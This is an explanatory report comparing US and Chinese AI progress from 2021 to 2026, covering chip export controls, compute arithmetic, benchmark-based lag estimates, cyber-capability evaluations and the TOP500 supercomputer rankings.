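# US and Chinese AI progress compared: model quality, algorithms and computing capacity, 2021 to 2026

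## What are software progress and hardware capacity, and why compare countries on each?

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. Judging which country is ahead requires comparing both their software progress and their hardware capacity. Software progress means better ways of designing and training models, which get more capability out of the same amount of computing. Hardware capacity means the specialized chips that do the computing, along with the buildings and electricity they need. At the end of 2026, China was some months behind in the quality of its best models and much further behind in chips, so ranking the two countries on either measure alone would be misleading.

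The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), ByteDance and Tencent. Several of the Chinese companies make their strong models open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, while the leading American companies mostly keep the parameters private and sell access. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that developers in both countries most want. Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of reports from the research group Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as of October 2026.

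### Compute and its units

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in an enormous number of small steps until the model predicts text well and then performs tasks well. Inference is running the finished model, and every answer to a user requires more computation. A developer pays for training once per model, plus a good deal of experimenting beforehand, and for inference as long as anyone uses the model. Mostly the same chips can do both jobs, so a company short of chips has to choose between building its next model and serving its current one.

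In AI, "compute" means computing power. It can refer to the chips that a company or country has, or to the number of arithmetic operations used for a task. Training compute, which follows the second sense, is the total number of operations used to train one model.

Speed connects the two. Engineers rate chips in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, manages about 10¹⁵ of these per second when each number takes up 16 bits. A data center with 100,000 of them therefore has a rated speed of

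100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The figures for xAI's Colossus support this. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put its performance at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. It was the fastest AI system they knew of in March 2025. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus that can support training large models.

Computing capacity multiplied by time gives the amount of computation performed. The 100,000-chip data center, running at its full rated speed for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), would perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Every training run gets less than that because chips are idle for part of the time, waiting for data and for each other. If the chips average 35% of their rated speed, the training compute is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. National capacity figures are nearly always sums of rated speeds, as they are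 in the work of Pilz and colleagues, so they are best read as upper limits.

Comparisons most often go wrong over number precision, the number of bits used to store each number. AI chips run faster when they can use fewer bits. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits, but AI needs far fewer. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in training from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8 between 2019 and 2025, and the newest chips also work at 4. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 roughly 0.07 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 64 bits, 1 × 10¹⁵ at 16 and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8. Because the speed of a single chip can vary thirtyfold in this way, a figure in FLOP/s means very little unless its precision is known.

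Because countries own a mixture of chips, analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. (Some newer counts use the B300, a much faster Nvidia chip, instead.) The H20, for example, is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, whose rated speed matches the H100's. By that estimate, 600,000 H20s make 100,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion measures arithmetic speed and leaves out memory. An H20 can read its memory slightly faster than an H100 can, and inference often has to wait on memory, so an H20 may be worth much more than a sixth of an H100 for serving users.

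### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. To measure it, researchers fix a target, such as a test score, and compare how many operations an older and a newer method need to reach it. If the older method needs 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the newer one 2 × 10²⁴, the newer method is four times as efficient. The gain may come from the network's design, the training procedure or cleaner data.

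Effective compute puts both kinds of progress into one number:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some baseline method. With invented figures for two developers:

- Developer 1: C = 10 × 10²⁵, A = 1, so E = 10 × 10²⁵.
- Developer 2: C = 1 × 10²⁵, A = 4, so E = 4 × 10²⁵.

Developer 2 has a tenth of Developer 1's physical compute but 40% of its effective compute. If Developer 1 learns the better method, its A also becomes 4, its E rises to 40 × 10²⁵, and the ratio of effective compute returns to ten to one. An algorithm that both sides use helps both but does not change the ratio between them, so a developer can offset a shortage of chips only with a method the other lacks.

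The formula is a simplification, because A differs with the scale of training and the task. A method may save a lot of compute in a large training run and almost none in a small one, and a gain in predicting text may not carry over to writing software. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also complicates the formula because it makes the student model look efficient, although some of the saving comes from compute that the stronger model's developer already used.

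### Why methods spread and chips stay put

A method is information and can spread in several ways. The most open is publication. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the parameters and a paper on the training method, which any American laboratory could read the same day. Researchers also take what they know from one employer to the next, though China depends less on people returning from abroad than outsiders long assumed. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work. A company that keeps its methods secret still has to sell its model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

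Secrecy slows the spread of software ideas. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and the leading American companies have mostly kept such details secret since. A company that is behind may have to rediscover a technique or wait for a leak. But once it knows the technique, it can use it without preventing the company that had it first from doing the same.

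Chips differ in that respect, because two developers cannot both run a training job on the same chip at full speed. Someone also has to make the chips, buy them, house them and power them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion and that the site needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. China is short of chips, but electricity is the requirement it meets most easily. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry whom Ostrovsky quotes, calls energy the input to AI on which the United States is least competitive.

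Even so, companies can use chips located in other countries. A company in Beijing can rent time on a machine in Malaysia, for example, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. "China's compute" might therefore mean the chips in China, the chips that Chinese companies own, or the chips that they can use, and the three totals differ. But because chips are physical, a government can license them and inspect them at a border, which is much harder to do with ideas.

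### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had slower links, so the rule didn't cover them.

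BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance (rated speed multiplied by the number of bits) and on performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within them. On December 2, 2024, BIS extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need and that China struggles to make. It also added 140 organizations to its trade blacklist.

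US policy on AI chip exports changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In April 2025 the government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a license. It agreed in July to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

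The H200 decision went much further. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and on January 13, 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Tang and Tran, shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, sellers must identify who will use the chips, and the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff. Ostrovsky cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that the rule could let China buy 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of chips the center expected Chinese manufacturers to produce in 2026.

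Very few of the H200 chips arrived, and for most of the year the obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, two people told Reuters in a story published by AsiaOne (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

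On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had also stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is hard to reconcile with the reported size of the Hong Kong stockpile, because at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip it would pay for only 80,000 to 100,000 chips. Kress's figure comes from company accounts, so it is more reliable than the count from two unnamed people. On either figure, few of the chips were in use on the mainland, where several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

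A BIS rule on renting compute, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than half a percent of Colossus. Congress was also close to writing some limits into law. On December 9, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House had put three export-control bills into its final version of the annual defense act. One of them would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, for at least 18 months.

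### A lag of months beside a gap of several times

In October 2026, after four years of these controls, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Yet Ostrovsky cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average.

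Converting a ratio of chips into a lag in months requires a growth rate. Suppose that both countries use equally good methods and devote the same share of their chips to their best model. A sevenfold shortage of compute would then cause a lag of only seven months if the effective compute behind the leading models grew about thirtyfold a year. Pilz and colleagues estimate that physical training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining six- or sevenfold growth each year, or else one of the two assumptions is wrong.

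## How far behind are the best Chinese models, and has the distance shrunk?

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average for 2023 to 2025. Analysts' estimates made during 2026 range from six weeks to ten months for how far the best Chinese models were behind. The analysts mostly agree on how the models scored, but they chose different tests and converted scores into time in different ways.

### Score gaps and time lags

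The simplest way to compare two models is by the gap between their scores on the same test, but that gap depends heavily on the test. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks (sets of test problems). On a high-school mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. Competition problems at that level no longer separate strong models, so a small gap on them is little evidence that two models are close in ability.

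A time lag puts results from different tests into one unit. It is the number of months since the leading country's best model stood where the follower's best model stands now. Turning a gap into a lag requires knowing how fast the leader was improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has an example based on data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half of the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, and the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. So

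lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

If the doubling had taken 11 months, the same ratio would have meant a lag of nearly nine months. A leader that speeds up can therefore pull further ahead in points while the lag in months stays the same or even falls.

Mozilla, like many analysts, compared open-weight models with closed ones, and people often use such figures as a proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that the two gaps are very similar, because open-weight models are mostly Chinese and closed ones mostly American. However, Alibaba sells access to its Qwen Max models without releasing the parameters, and some open-weight models are American.

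All these lags look backward, whereas a forward-looking lag forecasts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags for July 2026. The best Chinese model was about five months behind by the backward measure. But if Chinese scores continued on trend, China would match Mythos Preview, the strongest American model known at the time, around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it (90% range roughly 9 to 14 months). Roughly, the backward lag is the score gap divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and the forward lag is the same gap divided by the follower's rate, so the forward lag is longer when the follower improves more slowly than the leader.

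Forecasts of this kind are fragile. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests. The line reached zero on December 3, 2026, a date he did not take very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months throughout, and much of the apparent catching up came from coding. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

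The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Developers release models every few months, so the lag falls when a strong Chinese model appears and then grows by a day each day until the next one. The average over all days is therefore longer than the lag on a release day, when most of the headlines appear.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023

The longest series by country uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Averaging percentages would not work, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI instead borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and an unknown slope:

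expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values that best fit all the observed scores at once. A model tested on only some of the benchmarks still gets a capability score, and doing well on a hard benchmark raises that score more than doing well on an easy one. The units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 has 150.

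Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

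By December 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months, longer than the average for that series. The best Chinese models scored around 145, against 147 for o3 and 154 for Google's new Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI's May 2026 update found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capability scores. Its October 2025 analysis had found a gap of three months, or seven points. Neither figure is comparable with the seven-month lag for China, because the May update used a more generous rule for when a model has caught up. Capability scores have a margin of error, so Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better in more than 95% of simulated re-estimates. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly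 higher, the lag rose to six months. Eight points is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

The scores published with the May update roughly extend the Chinese series. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. The American frontier was last at that level just before Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, a clearly smaller gap than in December.

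### What a 39-point Arena lead means

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a much smaller-looking gap of 2.7%. It compared the two countries' best models on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464.

Arena points follow the Elo system from chess, in which only differences carry meaning. If d is the difference between two ratings, the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model (leaving out ties) is

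P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For d = 39 this gives 0.556, so the American model has a modest lead and would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. It does not measure how strongly voters prefer the American model, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, but the ratings would become 2,503 and 2,464 and the gap would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would widen the gap to 8.4%, though voters would still choose the American model 56% of the time.

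Two models can differ a lot in ability even if Arena users prefer one only 56% of the time, because people there mostly ask questions that both models can answer well, and they judge style as well as substance. CAISI's scale also uses 400-point steps, like Arena's, but it measures the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on that scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

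Percentage gaps in ordinary test scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on how hard the questions are, and questions that become too easy are usually replaced. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell to 6% in June from 9% in May, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Two months later, the best Chinese model was 28% below the American leader on a newly revised, harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, although Chinese models had not got worse.

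### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and for a few weeks many people thought the gap had closed. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages). In Arena's general text ranking, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that it also ranked second on the index of the testing company Vals AI, and judged that no open model had been so close to the frontier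 since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

Moonshot reported its own results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agentic tests (in which a model works through a task with software tools) made up 24 of the 35. The list included no cybersecurity tests, no tests of very long documents and little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

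The choice of index changes the estimated lag threefold. On Artificial Analysis scores, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, between GPT-5.3 Codex of early February and GPT-5.4 Pro of early March. Trend lines fitted to all the frontier models gave longer lags, about three months on the Artificial Analysis index and six on the ECI. The blog post attributes the difference mainly to what Artificial Analysis measures. Agentic work and short coding tasks made up 58% of its index at the time, and though these skills are useful, developers can readily train for them. The ECI covers a wider range of skills and fits the weight of each benchmark from the data.

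Other close assessments were nearer to the ECI figure. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He suspected it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also noted that its published scores came from its most expensive setting, which typically produced much more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests.

On the ECI, Kimi K3 was about as far behind on its release day as Kimi K2.6 had been in April. China's best score had risen by four points in three months, but the best American score had risen too. The gap in points did narrow somewhat. Mozilla found a five-point gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model on September 1, compared with the average of eight earlier in the year.

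### Why other tests show longer lags

Estimates of the lag can vary widely even for a single model, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. DeepSeek's technical report rated it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Yaroslavvb's interactive chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at 2.2 months, based on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months and judged the model similar to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

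Much of that spread comes from whether developers can see the test beforehand. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in training data, and developers can train models on similar problems until the score rises. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, relies on public tests. Epoch thinks it may understate the gap, plausibly because developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public benchmarks.

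Developers could not have practiced on two of the tests in CAISI's suite, PortBench and the semi-private portion of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. On the semi-private portion, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), scored below xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) on ARC-AGI-2.

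CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows the same pattern for the June 2026 model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Zhipu had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. It matched Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, where both scored 91%, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

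The measured gap also varies with the length and subject matter of the tasks. Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from cybersecurity, where governments test models closely because of the danger of misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 tests of narrow skills and put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps.

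Kimi K3 did not change this picture much. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two trials:

- On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available marks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. The strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.
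- In a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, against six and seven for the two best American models.

The two institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into months. They also switched off the American models' outer safety filters for the trials, so the results reflect what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers get. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months in judging from photographs how far someone had got in assembling IKEA furniture.

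### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind is the most quoted of the long estimates, but there are good reasons to be careful with it. The most serious is the weighting. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, two of which, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, had only one current test each. (The estimate also used some older benchmarks.) Those two tests were among DeepSeek's worst, and its cybersecurity score was estimated from a subset of the tasks. Results on the other seven tests were more mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics tests and one science test, and came within a point of it on the other science test. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could conclude from the same table that the lag was two months.

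The statistical model adds to the problem. It is a simpler relative of the one behind the ECI:

probability of success = σ(capability − difficulty)

The statistical model has no slope parameter, so it assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally well. It also gives each AI model a single capability score, which works well enough for one that is equally good at everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro was near the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking, and its single score averages the two.

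Outsiders also can't check the most important parts of the evaluation. PortBench is unpublished, and as of May CAISI had promised but not released a full description of the test and the method. CAISI also capped the amount of text each model could process on a task, which may lower the scores of models that reason at length. And CAISI has a stake in the result, since it belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, which describes the center's work as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

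CAISI has reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. It committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. Keeping a test secret is also the only sure way to stop developers from training for it, so secret and public tests both have drawbacks. The best support for the long estimate is the LessWrong comparison, which found a gap of 8 to 10 months using a different set of private tests.

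The objection about weighting still applies. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it left out abstract reasoning and estimated the lag at six months. The drop from eight months to six may partly reflect real progress and partly that omission. CAISI's published results don't separate the two.

### Unreleased American models

Every figure so far, except the forecast for Mythos Preview, dates models from their public release, but American companies sometimes have stronger models that the public can't use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic staff had access from February 24, 2026, and a limited group of outside organizations had it from April 7. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The two models are about equally capable by the estimates that scaling01 collected, with 161 ECI points for Mythos Preview and 160 for Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had a model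 of that class about three and a half months before its ordinary customers did.

This hardly distorts Kimi K3's lag by the backward measure, because K3 scored well below Mythos Preview and the models it did match were already on sale. Any distortion depends on how long the American companies kept those models to themselves before release, which nobody outside the companies knows. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add a month. But when a Chinese model matches Fable 5, its lag counted from the first internal use of Mythos Preview will be three and a half months longer than the public dates suggest.

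The size of the hidden lead also depends on the skill. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview and included it in its July report. Mythos Preview scored 57% on building working attacks from known software flaws, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. It was barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench, at 80% to 78%, and slightly behind it on a set of hacking puzzles.

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, made the same argument at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, warning that the true gap might be widening. He said Chinese developers were pleased with their standing among open models, but most of the large American models remained closed. He had little commercial reason to say this, since Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month. The publicly measured lag on the ECI had also grown, to about eight months by the end of 2025. But five months later, Zhipu's own GLM-5.2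 was one of the models that reduced it.

### Shrinking, steady or widening?

Because the tests differ so much, the direction of the gap is clearest when each measure is compared only with itself.

Lag in months behind the American or closed frontier:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, Chinese models | 14 (May) | 8 (December) | 5 (April) | 5 (July) |
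| Artificial Analysis index, open-weight models | 10 (December) | | 2 to 3 | 3 (December) |
| AISI cyber tests, open-weight models | | 6 to 10 | 4 to 7 | |
| CAISI, all subjects | | | 8 (April), 6 (June) | |
| Epoch AI cyber index, open-weight models | | | | 6 to 7 (October) |

The lag shrank between 2024 and the middle of 2026 on every measure that covers enough of the period, but not steadily. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. A month later, DeepSeek R1 brought open models closer to the frontier than they had ever been, according to the LessWrong comparison. Chinese developers then lost ground during 2025 and recovered most of it in the first half of 2026. The catch-up is therefore dramatic when measured from May 2024, but there is little trend from January 2025 onward.

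The gap since September is harder to measure because Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page shows that it retired several public benchmarks on which the leading models had come to score alike, and replaced them with harder tests of coding, office work and science. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reported on December 8 that private questions now carry 60% of the weight and that no Chinese model was left in the top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4 from the Shanghai company MiniMax, scored 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The article contrasts this 18-point gap with one of 4 points in January, but the comparison is unreliable because the January scores come from an older version of the index. On the new version, the gap had been 12 points a little over a month earlier. In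 that time the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the change of tests does not explain all of the widening.

Raschka's 93-day lag dates from the same week as the 18-point gap, and the two results are compatible. If the best American models gain seven points in a little over a month, they gain 18 in about three months. The gap in points grew while the lag stayed short because the leading models were improving so fast. Chinese developers will therefore have to improve faster than they did in the summer to keep the lag at three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

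The evidence suggests that the best Chinese models' lag narrowed a great deal between 2024 and mid-2026 and has since stopped narrowing. At the end of 2026, they are about three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and probably six months or more behind on private tests and in cybersecurity. Scores from November and December suggest the gap is widening, but they cover only a few weeks, and one strong Chinese release could narrow it again, as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 did after Chinese models fell further behind in 2025.

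## What does the TOP500 list of supercomputers say about AI?

The TOP500, the oldest public count of countries' computing power, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place from an American one, and it kept the lead in November. This is good evidence of China's skill in designing processors but weak evidence about AI, because the ranking is based on a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly needs and the largest AI machines are not on the list.

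### How LINPACK ranks the machines

The organizers drew up the first list in 1993 for a small conference in Mannheim and did not plan to repeat it, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). They made a second list later that year, found the comparison useful and kept going. Owners who want a place on the list send in a result on one benchmark, High Performance LINPACK, in which the machine solves a system of linear equations:

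Ax = b

Here A is an n × n table of numbers, b is a list of n known numbers, and x is the list of n unknowns. The system is dense, meaning that hardly any of the numbers in A are zero, so the machine cannot skip much of the work. It eliminates the unknowns one by one, as in school algebra, and then works backward to find their values. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations on 64-bit numbers. Dividing the number of operations by the running time gives the speed in FLOP/s. Owners choose n and usually make it about as large as memory allows, because a bigger problem keeps the processors busier.

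In the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), LineShine's n is 37,647,359. The table A therefore has 1.4 × 10¹⁵ entries and fills about 11 million gigabytes of memory, and solving the system takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. LineShine ran at 2.198 exaflop/s (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s), so it took about four and a half hours.

The TOP500 became a measure of national standing because it applies the same test to every machine, records its country and goes back more than 30 years. The National Science Board, which advises the US president and Congress, has used it in its official science indicators. The board's *Trends in High-Performance Computing* (2022) reported that China's share of the 500 systems rose from 8% in 2010 to 35% in 2021, while the American share fell from 55% to 30%. This count gives every system equal weight, and the board warned that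 most of the Chinese systems were less advanced machines doing routine work, such as running websites and office software.

### Chinese and American entries since 2020

The table gives each country's number of systems and, for some lists, its share of the combined LINPACK speed of all 500. The system counts come from TOP500's own announcements for November 2020 (*TOP500*, 2020), November 2022 (*ORNL’S EXAFLOP MACHINE FRONTIER KEEPS TOP SPOT*, 2022) and June 2025 (the report on its 65th list, which also gives China's count for November 2024). The other counts come from three insideHPC articles, *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021), *TOP500* (2021) and *A New Day for the TOP500* (2023), and from the chart site Voronoi, the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

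| List | Chinese systems | US systems | Chinese share of speed | US share of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 212 | 113 | 23% | 28% |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 | 16% | 31% |
| November 2021 | 173 | 150 | | |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 | | |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 | | |
| November 2024 | 63 | 172 | | 55% |
| June 2025 | 46 | 173 | 2% | 48% |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 | at least 12% | |
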